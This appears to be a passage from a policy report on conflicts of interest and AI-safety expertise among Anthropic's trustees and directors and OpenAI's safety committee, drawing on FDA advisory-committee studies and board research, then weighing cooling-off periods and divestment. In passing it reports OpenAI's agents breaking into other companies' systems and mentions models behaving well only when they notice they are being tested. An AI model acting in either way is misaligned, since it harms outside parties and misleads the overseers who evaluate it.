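### Anthropic's trustees

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees in 2023 after a year-long search. Besides Christiano and Matheny, they were Neil Buddy Shah, Kanika Bahl and Zach Robinson. Shah runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and chairs the trust. Bahl runs Evidence Action, a charity that provides services such as clean water in poor countries. Robinson was interim head of the American arm of Effective Ventures at the time.

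The trustees already had ties to people close to Anthropic's founders. Karnofsky, by then Daniela Amodei's husband, had co-founded GiveWell, which recommends charities. Shah had been a managing director of GiveWell, which had directed large grants to Bahl's charity. Robinson had been chief of staff at Open Philanthropy. The trust's rules removed the most direct financial conflict but left ties of friendship, past employment and philanthropic funding.

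The trust soon lost the two members who knew most about AI. When Anthropic announced a new director in May 2024, it said that Matheny had left in December 2023 to avoid possible conflicts with RAND's policy work, and that Christiano had left in April 2024 to become head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI). Christiano was the trust's only technical safety researcher, and he left before it could elect most of Anthropic's board. Both departures were proper, but they show the difficulty of recruiting experts who are also in demand as government advisers.

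The next trustees came from other fields:

- **Richard Fontaine** joined in June 2025. He runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank that has received Open Philanthropy money for work on AI. Anthropic emphasised his experience at the State Department and the National Security Council.
- **Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar** joined in January 2026, as Bahl and Robinson left. He was a former justice of California's Supreme Court and, according to Anthropic (2026), had co-led the state's working group on frontier AI models.
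- **Ben Bernanke**, who chaired the Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis, joined in July 2026.
- **Christopher Stubbs**, the Harvard physicist, joined in October 2026.

When Bernanke joined, Anthropic summarised the trustees' experience as "global health, national security, law, policy, and economics", which leaves out AI safety. Yet in October the company's registration statement said the trust was intended to have trustees with expertise in "AI safety, national security, public policy, and social enterprise". Anthropic had used almost the same description in 2023, when Christiano was a trustee. That description fits the current four trustees less well, unless AI safety includes any serious thought about AI's effects on the world.

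Some people do use the term that broadly. Before Stubbs joined, Kingston, a professor of business ethics who has followed the trust's membership, thought the trust might represent foreign policy and economic disruption well, but loss of control less well. He also noted that Bernanke had endorsed a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Bernanke may well take the danger seriously, but endorsing a book doesn't qualify him to judge whether a particular test of a model was any good.

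Stubbs comes closest to filling the gap. According to Kahn, Stubbs belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on defence and technology, and has written about the difficulty of reproducing AI-assisted research when a model answers the same question differently each time. He has spent his career deciding whether surprising measurements are real. He could probably spot a weak statistical argument from a developer's managers, but he would need help to tell whether testers had drawn out a model's full ability.

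Cuéllar's departure raises a different worry, which is that trustees may hope for a job at the company they oversee. *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he became Anthropic's chief global affairs officer in August 2026. He now reports to Daniela Amodei, whose company he had helped oversee. Anthropic still listed him as a trustee when Bernanke joined in July, so at most a few weeks separated the two roles. He had planned to return to Stanford that summer, and nothing suggests that he did his work as a trustee badly. Still, banning trustees from owning shares does not stop them from hoping to be hired. Trustees also reportedly earn hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, which some might be reluctant to lose.

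Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has not had five members since Matheny left in December 2023. It had only three for more than a year after Christiano left, and one seat was still empty after Stubbs joined. The trust could therefore have added someone with Christiano's skills without giving up a diplomat or an economist.

### The directors the trust chose

The trustees have appointed experienced executives. They chose Jay Kreps in 2024, Reed Hastings in 2025 and Vas Narasimhan in April 2026. Kreps co-founded Confluent, which makes software for moving data between computer systems, so he understood large-scale computing. Hastings co-founded Netflix, and The Standard reports that he is now the lead independent director. Narasimhan trained as a doctor and runs Novartis.

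Anthropic said that Narasimhan's appointment gave trust-appointed directors a majority of the seven seats, but he, Kreps and Hastings account for only three of the four needed. Kingston first inferred that the fourth was Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft who had joined in February, but later thought it was more likely Daniela Amodei. If it was Amodei, the majority meant to balance the founders and investors included Anthropic's president.

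Kreps served only briefly. Palazzolo's organisation chart, *Anthropic*, listed him as a director when it was last updated on 18 May 2026, and Kingston says he stepped down four days later. When Anthropic filed for its listing in October, Financial Express counted six directors: the two Amodeis, the investor Yasmin Razavi, Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan.

Dario Amodei is a safety expert. He led research at OpenAI and in 2016 co-wrote, with Christiano and others, an influential paper on practical problems in AI safety. Anthropic's board therefore has technical knowledge, but it seems to come only from management. No outside director has done the kind of work that would let her challenge Amodei as an equal when he presents evidence that a model is safe.

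Narasimhan's experience in drug development is useful to Anthropic's safety and risk committee. Anthropic noted that he had overseen the development of more than 35 medicines, and he presumably knows how a trial can miss a rare side effect. But he also runs a company that Anthropic might supply or compete with. Financial Express reports that Anthropic has opened a molecular biology laboratory and bought a biotechnology start-up for $400 million.

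Anthropic also pays its outside directors partly in stock. Under a policy from September 2026, each receives $100,000 a year in cash and, from 2027, $325,000 a year in stock, according to Financial Express. Narasimhan gets another $30,000 for chairing the pay committee, so stock would make up about 71% of his $455,000. A safety expert who joined with no Anthropic stock would receive $975,000 of it over three years, before any change in its price.

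### Expertise and ties compared

The table lists the outside directors and trustees whose appointments are most relevant to safety expertise. "Expert" means the person had done technical work on AI safety before taking the seat.

| Person | Seat | Expert? | Background | Main ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holden Karnofsky | OpenAI board, 2017–2021 | No | Grant-making | Ran OpenAI's funder; family tie to Anthropic's founders |
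| Tasha McCauley | OpenAI board, 2018–2023 | No | Technology business | Effective Ventures; RAND under Matheny |
| Helen Toner | OpenAI board, 2021–2023 | No | AI policy | Open Philanthropy, as employee and grantee |
| Zico Kolter | OpenAI board and SSC, since 2024 | Yes | Robustness, attacks on models | Gray Swan, which has worked with OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Paul Christiano | Anthropic trust, 2023–2024; OpenAI Foundation board and SSC, since 2026 | Yes | Alignment, model testing | Former OpenAI employee; government adviser |
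| Jason Matheny | Anthropic trust, 2023 | No | Security policy | RAND |
| Neil Buddy Shah | Anthropic trust, since 2023 | No | Global health | Formerly at GiveWell |
| Kanika Bahl | Anthropic trust, 2023–2026 | No | Global health | Her charity's GiveWell grants |
| Zach Robinson | Anthropic trust, 2023–2026 | No | Charity management | Open Philanthropy; effective altruist charities |
| Richard Fontaine | Anthropic trust, since 2025 | No | National security | Open Philanthropy grants to his think tank |
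| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Anthropic trust, January–August 2026 | No | Law, AI policy | Left to become an Anthropic executive |
| Ben Bernanke | Anthropic trust, since July 2026 | No | Economics | Trustee's pay |
| Christopher Stubbs | Anthropic trust, since October 2026 | No | Physics | Trustee's pay; advises the government through JASON |
| Jay Kreps | Anthropic board, 2024–2026 | No | Data software | Ran Confluent |
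| Reed Hastings | Anthropic board, since 2025 | No | Technology business | Director's pay in stock |
| Chris Liddell | Anthropic board, since February 2026 | No | Finance, government | Director's pay in stock; Trump's first White House |
| Vas Narasimhan | Anthropic board, since April 2026 | No | Medicine, drug development | Director's pay in stock; runs Novartis |

The two experts have some of the most direct ties to developers, whereas Bernanke and Stubbs have almost none.

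Other large developers have done no better at appointing safety experts as directors. In 2025, no outside director of Alphabet, Meta or Microsoft was known for technical research on AI safety. Alphabet's chairman, John Hennessy, is an eminent computer scientist known for designing processors. xAI made Dan Hendrycks, a well-known safety researcher, an adviser but not a director.

### Whether experts were unavailable or companies preferred others

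One explanation for this record is that the companies looked for independent experts and could not get them. OpenAI, Anthropic and the US government all turned to Christiano within a few years, so there probably aren't many experts like him. Such experts also have other work they consider important, as Christiano's departure from the trust showed. The fight over Toner's paper may also have discouraged people who valued their freedom to criticise.

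At least at Anthropic, the company's own accounts of its appointments fit a second explanation better. After Christiano left, the trust gained four trustees and chose at least three directors, and none of them was a safety expert. Anthropic presented these people as the ones it wanted. When Liddell joined, Anthropic quoted Daniela Amodei as saying that his kind of judgement and experience was "exactly what we seek on our board". Companies routinely praise new directors, so her words alone prove little. But Anthropic did not say in these announcements that it was also looking for a safety expert, and it left trustee seats open for long periods.

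The shortage is also a weaker excuse for not appointing safety experts as directors than as trustees, because directors may own shares. Under the middle assumptions of the earlier estimate of the candidate pool, about 19 experts outside the developers would be willing to serve on a board that did not exclude candidates over shares or grants. Even half that number would exceed the one or two that Anthropic needed.

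Anthropic could have had a sensible reason for choosing Liddell and Narasimhan over safety researchers, since they might fill gaps in the company's knowledge. Its founders and staff include many safety researchers, but few of them have run a listed company, negotiated with a government or managed an economic crisis. However, these researchers work for the people whose decisions the board is supposed to check, which weakens this argument.

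The timing of OpenAI's appointments suggests that the company found experts more easily when it needed them. Kolter joined three months after OpenAI set up the SSC, during a period when several senior safety staff had left. Christiano joined after OpenAI's agents had broken into other companies' systems, and weeks before its deadline for naming a second director who served only the Foundation. He did not have to leave his government job to accept, so a change in his availability probably doesn't explain the timing. But he may have become more willing as he grew more pessimistic about the risk, and it is not publicly known whether OpenAI had asked him before.

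Both explanations are probably partly right. Experts with no ties are so scarce that even a determined board might not find one, but experts whose ties a board could disclose and manage were available to Anthropic as well as OpenAI. Neither company has said how many safety experts it approached or how many refused. Anthropic could provide better evidence by filling the empty seat on its trust, or the seventh seat on its board if that is still vacant, with someone who has tested frontier models. If it tried and failed, it could publish the candidates' reasons for refusing, without their names, so that other boards would know what they would have to change.

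## What drug regulation and corporate boards show about expertise and conflicts

The US Food and Drug Administration has spent decades deciding whether to take advice from experts who have ties to drug companies. Studies of its advisers suggest that such ties shifted their votes slightly and rarely changed a committee's decision. But those ties were small compared with the $85 million of stock that a former AI researcher might own. Studies of corporate boards suggest that independent directors can make a company perform worse when they cannot easily find out what is happening inside it.

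### How the FDA seats experts with conflicts

The FDA asks committees of outside advisers whether a drug or medical device is safe and effective, then makes the decision itself. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) examined 409 meetings between 2010 and 2021 and found that 88% of the agency's actions matched the committees' votes. In 2007 the FDA had 48 committees and panels with about ten standing members each, so it needed experts for nearly 500 seats.

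FDA advisers are part-time government employees while they serve, and a criminal law bars government employees from matters in which they have a financial interest. Before each meeting, advisers report their shares, consulting fees, grants and other such interests to the agency. The FDA can still seat someone with a disqualifying interest by granting a waiver, usually because its need for her services outweighs the potential conflict. A full waiver lets her vote, while a limited one may let her speak but not vote.

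The FDA grants conflict-of-interest waivers because it often wants the same experts as the companies it regulates. McComas (2005), in *Conflicted scientists*, called this the "shared pool" dilemma. FDA staff and former advisers described the same problem to the GAO for its report *FDA Advisory Committees*. According to the National Academies' *Ensuring Committee Integrity*, conflicts of interest were already affecting the FDA's ability to use its committees when David Kessler ran the agency in the 1990s.

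Congress tightened the conflict-of-interest rules for FDA advisory committees in 2007, after negative publicity (Williams 2009, *FDA Advisory Committee Conflict of Interest*). The new law allowed a waiver only when a committee needed the person's essential expertise, and it capped the number of waivers each year. The cap fell in steps to three-quarters of the FDA's 2007 waiver rate by 2012. In August 2008 the agency went further than the law and said it would generally refuse a waiver to anyone whose family had more than $50,000 at stake.

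Congress lifted the cap in 2012. Supporters argued that strict rules had made committee seats hard to fill, but the cap was only one possible cause of vacancies. The $50,000 limit came from the FDA's own guidance, which the new law did not repeal. The agency's recruiting was also narrow. Officials thought word of mouth worked best, although it produced few names, and GAO found that a wider search might have eased the problem. An AI developer that blames a shortage of experts for an empty seat should be able to explain how widely it looked.

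### Whether the FDA could have found equally good people without ties

In 2007 the FDA paid a consulting firm, Eastern Research Group, to study whether advisers with conflicts were more expert than the rest and whether the agency could replace them. *Measuring Conflict of Interest and Expertise on FDA Advisory Committees* (Ackerley, Eyraud and Mazzotta, 2007) examined 124 standing members who attended 16 meetings, 32 of whom had needed conflict-of-interest waivers. The researchers scored each member's expertise on years of experience, years of clinical practice, number of publications and h-index, then converted each measure to a scale from 0 to 1 and averaged the four. A scientist has an h-index of 20 if 20 of her papers have at least 20 citations each and the rest have no more than 20.

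Members with waivers scored 0.40 on average, and the others scored 0.31. All else equal, a member would need about 260 more publications or nearly 14 more years of experience to make up that difference. But the score reflects a long and productive career and does not measure knowledge of the drug on the agenda. On a similar score for AI, a senior professor who has never tested a frontier model would easily outscore a 30-year-old who tests them every week.

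The median conflict was worth $14,500, and the size of a member's conflict had almost no correlation with their expertise score. The FDA could therefore have turned away the people with the largest conflicts without expecting to lose its best advisers. The same may not be true of AI, where a developer's earliest and most senior staff tend to have the most stock.

The researchers then tried to replace 17 members who had received waivers for four meetings. In about 88 hours of searching they found 70 candidates in the right fields. The candidates' average score was 0.54, although it left out clinical practice. FDA staff searched the candidates' journal articles for statements about their finances and sorted them into four groups:

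- 32 had disclosed a financial tie to a drug company.
- 5 had an indirect tie, such as a company grant.
- 30 had stated that they had no conflicts.
- 3 had published nothing that settled the question.

On paper, the 30 could have replaced the 17 members in every field except pharmacology. But when FDA staff ran the same search on the 17 members, all of whom had needed waivers, they found direct financial ties for only 11. Three of the 17 had stated in print that they had no conflicts.

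Those errors allow a rough correction. If the search misclassified conflicted candidates at the same rate, about 49 of the 70 had conflicts and 21 did not. With those numbers, the search would be expected to give results very close to the actual ones, which were 31 candidates with a disclosed tie, six with an indirect one, 30 who claimed to have none and three with no information. A sample of 17 is small, and journals define conflicts differently from the FDA, but the number of candidates without conflicts was probably closer to 21 than to 30.

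Ackerley and colleagues concluded that it was "speculative" whether the FDA could assemble a committee without conflicts, and that trying would cost more and could delay decisions. Several public interest groups looked at the same data and disagreed, telling the FDA's commissioner that the agency could easily find qualified people, according to FDAnews' *FDA Can Find Unconflicted Advisory Committee Members, Groups Say* (2007). Quality Digest's *FDA Could Find Independent Experts* (2007) carried a similar reply from the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group.

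"Easily" is an overstatement, because nobody asked the 70 candidates whether they would serve. If one in four agreed, as in the middle estimate for AI experts, the 21 would supply about five replacements for 17 members. But the researchers stopped after 88 hours, and medicine is a large enough field that they could have kept going. The FDA had an interest in the answer, since it was defending its use of waivers. It paid for the study, carried out the search for conflicts and helped write that part of the report.

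An AI developer would run out of candidates before it had rejected 70, because even the generous estimate of the pool is about 40 people.

### How ties affected votes

The best example for critics of the waivers is a 2005 meeting about three painkillers called COX-2 inhibitors. Advisers who had taken consulting fees from the drugs' makers cast 93% of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56% for advisers without conflicts. Without the conflicted advisers' votes, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market.

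Lurie and colleagues (2006) described that meeting in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* but found nothing as dramatic in their own sample. They read the transcripts of 221 drug committee meetings from 2001 to 2004. At least one adviser declared a conflict at 73% of the meetings, and the FDA rarely excluded anyone. Lurie's team could analyse votes on specific drugs at 76 meetings, and removing every adviser with a conflict would not have changed the outcome at any of them.

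Excluding members with conflicts of interest would have made the vote less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at eight. Many of the votes were unanimous, which weakens this as evidence of bias. If a committee supports a drug by 12 votes to none, removing any three members cuts the margin to nine, even if those three judged the drug as everyone else did.

Comparing advisers within the same meeting is a better test. Lurie's team found 23 meetings with a split vote and at least one conflict. In these meetings, advisers with a tie to any affected company were 10% more likely to vote for the drug than colleagues without one. Strangely, the effect came from advisers with ties to a competitor of the drug's maker, who were 20% more likely to support the drug. Advisers with ties to the maker itself were less likely to support it, but that result came from only 11 meetings and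 could easily be chance.

The FDA argued that these advisers had voted against their own financial interests, so the findings were evidence that money had not corrupted the committees. Lurie's team suggested that advisers with ties to any drug company might also be friendlier to the whole industry. The disagreement matters for AI because a researcher with Anthropic shares would be expected to be hard on OpenAI if ties influence her mainly through money, but may be lenient with both companies if they influence her mainly through outlook.

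Eastern Research Group later repeated the analysis for the FDA with more than twice as many votes. *Financial Conflict-of-Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings* (Ackerley, Eyraud and colleagues, 2009) covered 172 meetings from 2001 to early 2008, including some on devices and vaccines. The 10% difference shrank to 7%, and a difference of that size could be due to chance. Advisers with ties to competitors still seemed more likely to support the product, but only one of the two statistical tests showed a clear effect.

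In this larger sample, removing the conflicted advisers would have changed the result at seven of 139 meetings. Six of the changes would have created or broken a tie. The seventh would have reversed a nine-to-six vote in 2007 that the benefits of FluMist, a nasal flu vaccine, exceeded its risks for young children.

Two economists, Golec and Cooper, studied whether FDA advisory committees with conflicts of interest surprised investors. According to RAPS's *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees*, such committees made up most of their sample but accounted for only 42% of the approvals that surprised the stock market. This is mildly reassuring at best. Investors who knew about the conflicts could have allowed for them in advance, and bias can make a committee predictable.

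None of these studies checked whether the advisers were right. They compare advisers who have ties to drug companies with colleagues who don't, and those with ties may know more, as the 2007 expertise scores suggest. If an expert with such ties disagrees with eleven colleagues, she may be biased or she may have understood something they missed. To find out which, someone would have to follow the drugs for years and see which ones harmed patients.

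### A tie to one company or to several

An adviser who consults for five drug companies depends less on each one than an adviser who consults for only one. In *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, Pham-Kanter (2014) tested whether advisers with ties to several companies vote differently from those with a tie to only one. She analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 advisers at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011.

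Her results compare advisers' odds of voting for the sponsor, the company whose drug the committee is reviewing. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The last column converts these results into percentages, assuming 60% of advisers without ties vote for the sponsor.

| Adviser's ties | Odds relative to an adviser with no ties | Chance of voting for the sponsor |
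|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 60% (assumed) |
| Sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 | 64% |
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 69% |
| Served on advisory boards for the sponsor only | 4.97 | 88% |

Pham-Kanter concluded that advisers with ties only to the sponsor seemed biased towards it, while those who also had ties to its competitors did not. This contrast is plausible but uncertain. Only the result for the first group is statistically significant, but a rough calculation from her published p-values suggests that the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance.

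The result for advisory boards is much larger. But companies presumably invite people who already like their products, so a seat may reflect a favourable opinion rather than cause it. A similar doubt applies to researchers an AI developer has hired as consultants.

The lesson for an AI board is to consider how much a candidate depends on one developer, as well as how many ties she has. By this standard, Zico Kolter's interest in Gray Swan, which works with both OpenAI and Anthropic, is less worrying than an interest in a company that served only OpenAI would be. Pham-Kanter told Relias Media that simply counting ties would "lose some good along with the bad".

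### Money that reaches an adviser through her organisation

The FDA's rules deal mainly with money that goes directly to an adviser. Its committees also include patient and consumer representatives, who seldom consult for drug companies but often help run charities those companies support. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) traced these links for 234 voting meetings between 2013 and 2022.

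At 38% of the meetings, at least one representative was active in an organisation that received drug company money that year. At 11%, the money came from the maker of the drug under review. The true figures are probably higher, because the researchers counted an organisation as having no drug company donors if they could not identify any. They did not test whether the money affected how the representatives voted.

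The FDA treats such a link as an "appearance issue", which does not require an adviser to step aside, and it can authorise her to take part without telling the public. Advisers are supposed to report these links, but the relevant section of the disclosure form, "Other Involvements", takes up about 2% of the form and doesn't mention charities. In April 2025 the agency said it would keep employees of the companies it regulates off its committees wherever the law allowed. That change deals with the most visible ties, but industry's representatives already had no vote, and people from charities that depend on industry can still serve as voting members.

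Indirect funding may matter more in AI safety than in drug regulation, because many AI safety researchers work at small nonprofits with one main donor. A board that copied the FDA's disclosure form could learn about a candidate's $10,000 consulting fee but not about the grant that pays her whole team.

### What independent directors need to know

Corporate boards offer evidence on the opposite problem of directors who are independent but poorly informed. Their effect is hard to measure because companies choose their own directors. If a struggling company adds independent directors to reassure investors, a simple comparison will make independence look harmful.

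Anzhela Knyazeva, Diana Knyazeva and Ronald Masulis used geography to get around this problem in *The Supply of Corporate Directors and Board Independence* (2013). Companies recruit many directors locally, so a company with few other headquarters nearby has fewer candidates. In the S&P 1500, an index of American companies of various sizes, they found that companies near a larger pool of potential directors had more independent boards. They then used the size of the local pool to predict each board's independence, and found that companies with higher predicted independence had higher value and better operating performance. This assumes that the local pool affects a company only through its board, which is debatable because a business centre also offers skilled staff and investors.

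Their findings support the idea that scarcity makes boards less independent, except at the largest quarter of companies, presumably because those companies can attract directors from anywhere. Frontier developers can also attract directors from anywhere, but this helps them much less because safety experts are scarce worldwide.

*When Are Outside Directors Effective?* (2010), by Ran Duchin, John Matsusaka and Oguzhan Ozbas, studies a rule change that followed the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies in the early 2000s. The new rules required audit committees to consist entirely of independent directors. Some companies already complied, while others had to add outsiders. The paper compares what happened next at companies that were easy to understand and companies that were not. It measures how easy a company was to understand using data on stock analysts, including how many followed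 the company and how much their profit forecasts differed.

Company performance improved after outside directors joined when information was easy to acquire, and got worse when it was hard to acquire. An average across all companies would have hidden both effects.

This is the strongest evidence here that independent directors can do harm when they are uninformed, but it has limits. By the researchers' measure, a frontier developer such as Anthropic might look easy to understand because many analysts will follow it. But those analysts will be forecasting its sales, which does not help a director decide whether a model behaved well only because it had noticed it was being tested. The researchers also treat the difficulty of getting information as a feature of the company, when it depends on the director as well. A safety expert may need only an hour to understand a test report that baffles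 a banker. It seems reasonable to infer that an expert would be more useful on the same board, but Duchin and his colleagues did not compare experts with laypeople.

*Board Expertise* (2014), by Nishant Dass and colleagues, comes closer to that comparison by studying directors from industries that supply a company or buy from it. Such a director has relevant knowledge and a possible conflict, since her own employer may gain when the company pays more or charges less. Companies with a larger information gap about the related industries were more likely to have these directors. Companies with such directors tended to have higher value, especially where information problems were worse, and coped better with shocks to the industry. Dass and colleagues tried to correct for companies choosing their own directors, but such corrections depend on assumptions that nobody can fully check.

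Their results seem to favour accepting a conflict in return for knowledge. But the nearest equivalents at OpenAI are directors who run companies that are its customers, not safety researchers. Adam D'Angelo, for example, runs a company that sells access to OpenAI's models. Shareholders may well benefit from his knowledge of the business. A director whose company is waiting for the next model could also raise the value of the developer's shares by approving the model too soon, and that would be counted as a success in a study of shareholder value.

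### A biased expert or an uninformed outsider

A hypothetical example shows how biased an expert would have to be to do no better than an uninformed outsider. Suppose managers propose 100 releases, ten of them dangerous. An expert without ties to the company recognises seven of the ten and objects. An outsider who can't interpret the evidence and objects to one release in ten at random would, on average, object to one of the dangerous ones. An outsider who simply trusted the managers would object to none. An expert with ties to the company would have to suppress six of her seven objections to do as badly as the outsider who objects at random.

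The biases at the FDA were smaller than that. In the table based on Pham-Kanter's results, 40% of advisers without ties vote against the sponsor, compared with 31% of those with a tie only to the sponsor. If bias explains the whole difference, it suppresses a little under a quarter of objections. Among advisers who served only on the sponsor's advisory boards, 12% vote against the sponsor, so on the same assumption bias suppresses 70% of objections. Even these advisers would catch more dangerous releases than someone guessing.

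The example understates the harm of the expert's bias because it assumes that the bias suppresses her objections at random. A financial tie matters most when a delay would be expensive, so she might object to several minor releases but approve the flagship model that she should have stopped. Her approval could also do more harm than an outsider's, because colleagues who can't evaluate the evidence would take it as proof that the model was safe.

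The main reason not to rely on the FDA's numbers is that they come from advisers with much smaller financial ties than an AI researcher may have. When Lurie's team did its research, the rules automatically excluded anyone with more than $100,000 invested in an affected company. A researcher with $85 million of a developer's stock has 850 times that limit. Studies of FDA advisers can't show how someone votes with that much at stake, so the evidence supports tolerating consulting fees and modest grants more than it supports tolerating large shareholdings.

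One biased vote also matters more on a small committee. About 12 advisers attended an average FDA meeting. If 12 colleagues were each equally likely to vote either way, they would split evenly 23% of the time, leaving a thirteenth member to decide. On a committee of five, the other four would split evenly 38% of the time. Real votes are less random, but influence over colleagues makes the difference larger. Lurie's team found no sign that conflicted advisers swayed the rest of the committee, most of whom were scientists or doctors with views of their own. A lone safety expert on an AI board would have colleagues with much more reason to defer to her.

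FDA advisers also meet in public. An official reads out their conflicts of interest at the start of the meeting, and the agency publishes a transcript. Fear of public criticism may restrain an adviser who wants to help a client, but it would restrain a director much less because boards meet in private. The FDA also makes the final decision after its advisers vote, whereas OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee may be the last body to consider whether to stop a release.

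Researchers have many drug votes and share prices to study, but AI disasters will, one hopes, stay too rare for the same kind of analysis. Suppose that one release in 1,000 led to a disaster when directors had no ties and two in 1,000 when they did. Detecting that difference would take thousands of releases. As a partial substitute, developers could publish, after a delay, how directors with and without ties voted on each release. Researchers could then compare the two groups' votes, as Lurie's team did using the FDA's transcripts.

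## Cooling-off periods, divestment and recusal

A developer that wants to appoint a safety expert with ties to it can require her to wait before joining the board, sell her shares, or recuse herself from decisions her ties affect. None of these remedies addresses every tie. A former researcher who waits five years may still own $50 million of the company's stock, and one who sells all her stock may still be married to the head of testing. Each remedy also has a drawback, usually that the developer loses candidates or some of their knowledge.

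### Waiting before joining a board

A cooling-off period before service is the time a candidate must wait between leaving a developer and joining its board. By the end, the developer's managers no longer control her pay or promotion, and she has had time to make friends elsewhere. She is also less likely to have to judge her own work. A researcher who built a developer's safeguards last year has a personal reason to believe they work, but within a year or two the company will probably have replaced much of what she built.

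A one-year cooling-off period does not affect the shares a former employee holds in a developer, and it can give her new ties to the industry. She still needs an income, and the obvious employers are rival developers, companies that test models, and nonprofits whose donors own AI stock. If she spends the year at a testing company whose biggest client is her old employer, she complies with a rule about employment but still depends on that developer for her salary. The developer could also hire her as a consultant for the year, or promise her a board seat on the day she resigns. A useful rule would treat all paid work for the developer, direct or indirect, as employment, and forbid the board to offer her a seat before the period ends.

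The table compares gaps of one, three and five years. Its last column starts from the earlier middle estimate of 19 experts outside the developers who would be willing to serve if boards ignored shares and grants. It assumes that ten of the 19 once worked for a developer and that two of those ten left in each of the past five years. Nobody has counted these people, so the column only illustrates the arithmetic.

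| Gap | Doublings in the length of task a model can complete | Growth in task length | Experts left, out of 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 3 | 8 times | 17 |
| Three years | 9 | 512 times | 13 |
| Five years | 15 | 32,768 times | 9 |

The last column applies if a past job at any developer counts. If each board excluded only its own company's former staff, and the ten had worked at six different companies, even a five-year gap would exclude fewer than two candidates per board on average. The narrower rule would let a researcher move straight from one developer to a rival's board while her knowledge of her old employer's secrets was still current. A short gap would also reduce that risk, because the secrets would lose some of their value while she waited.

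### How quickly an expert's knowledge ages

The middle columns of the table use a common measure of AI progress, the length of task that a model can complete at a given success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. According to several estimates from 2026, including ones by the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, this length doubles about every four months. At that rate, if a model can manage a one-hour task today, its successor in three years could manage a 512-hour task, or about 13 weeks of full-time work. In five years the figure would be 16 working years.

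The longer projections are too uncertain to take literally. METR, which developed the measure, considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so it could not use them to confirm even the 512-hour figure. The projections also depend heavily on the doubling time, which was about seven months from 2019 to 2025. At that slower rate, task length would grow about 35 times in three years.

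The measure also describes the systems rather than what a person knows about them. Knowing how to track down a bug stayed useful even as computers became thousands of times faster during many programmers' careers. An expert who spends three years away from frontier models will lose some kinds of knowledge quickly and keep others for decades.

An expert in a cooling-off period will soon be out of date on how developers train their models, which instructions and tools bring out a model's full ability, and which tricks get past its safeguards. In 2023, Kolter's team found strings of gibberish that got past chatbots' safeguards, but those strings are probably of little use now. An expert who tested a new model with only those strings might think it safe because it resisted them.

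Knowledge of how to design a test lasts much longer. In 2036 it will still be true that 300 failed attacks are consistent with a failure rate near 1%, and that an automated search can find attacks that people miss, as Kolter's work showed. Arguments for safety also tend to fail in familiar ways. The people who built a safeguard may be the only ones who tested it, or managers may have chosen the passing score after seeing the result. An expert who has seen these problems before can ask about them even if she has never used the model.

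What an expert does during a cooling-off period probably matters more than its length. Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in 2026, so he would have satisfied even a five-year rule. He spent part of that time testing new models for the US government, and his knowledge is presumably much more current than that of someone who spent five years teaching. An expert without such a job could partly catch up if the developer gave her a month with its models and testing staff before her first vote.

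A one-year gap seems a better default than three or five. Rapid progress makes an expert's knowledge stale, but it also means that a developer soon replaces the systems she worked on, so much of the benefit of waiting comes early. A long gap would be especially harmful if Christiano is right that AI could take over AI research entirely within several months to several years. He wrote that six months after that, algorithms might have improved more than they have since researchers invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, nearly a decade ago.

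A listed developer with a one-year cooling-off period could appoint a former researcher to its board 18 months after she left, but it could not count her as independent under the stock exchanges' three-year look-back rule.

### Waiting after leaving a board

A director who hopes to work for the developer later has a conflict of interest while still on the board. She may avoid annoying the managers who could hire her, even if nobody has mentioned a job. A one-year cooling-off period would have delayed Cuéllar's move from Anthropic's trust to its management until the summer of 2027.

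Auditors face a similar temptation, since companies often recruit finance staff from the firms that check their accounts. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, an accounting firm may not audit a listed American company whose chief executive or a top finance officer worked on the company's audit for that firm within the previous year. The company can still hire an auditor into one of these jobs sooner, but it would have to find a new accounting firm, so both the company and the firm have a reason to wait out the year.

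Former US officials may never represent someone else before the government on a specific matter, such as a contract or lawsuit, that they handled themselves. Most senior officials must also wait a year before lobbying their old agency. An official who made key decisions on a contract worth more than $10 million may not accept pay from the contractor for a year, but may work for a division that makes different products. Officials must stay out of matters that affect a company while they are negotiating with it for a job.

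The rule on contractors is the closest match for a safety director, who approves a developer's releases much as an official approves a contract. But a year's wait would weaken her incentive only slightly. If she expected to work at the developer for ten years afterwards, the wait would cost her about a tenth of the pay. A longer ban would weaken the incentive more, but it might also deter her from joining the board. A researcher who became a director at 35, served for six years and then had to wait another three would be 44 before she could work there, and few other employers could offer her comparable models to study.

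The developer, rather than the director, should promise a cooling-off period, because California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, generally refuses to enforce contracts that stop people from taking jobs. A developer can still adopt a public policy against hiring its own former safety directors for a year. OpenAI could add such a policy to its commitments to California and Delaware, which would let someone outside the company enforce it. The policy should also cover consulting and large grants to the director's next employer, because the developer could use either to reward her without hiring her.

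Directors should also have to report any discussion of a job as soon as it begins, and recuse themselves from release decisions until it ends. A director could still vaguely hope to be hired, which no rule can detect.

### Selling or giving away shares

Divestment removes a candidate's financial interest if she sells everything and the company pays her in cash from then on, but her friendships and her loyalty to former colleagues remain. Divestment would also add few candidates. Under the middle assumptions used earlier, excluding shareholders reduces the number of senior experts outside the developers from 77 to 46. If all 31 shareholders agreed to sell, the final pool would grow from about three people to six. Boards that kept the ban on shares but accepted experts with grants from interested funders would have about 12 people to choose from.

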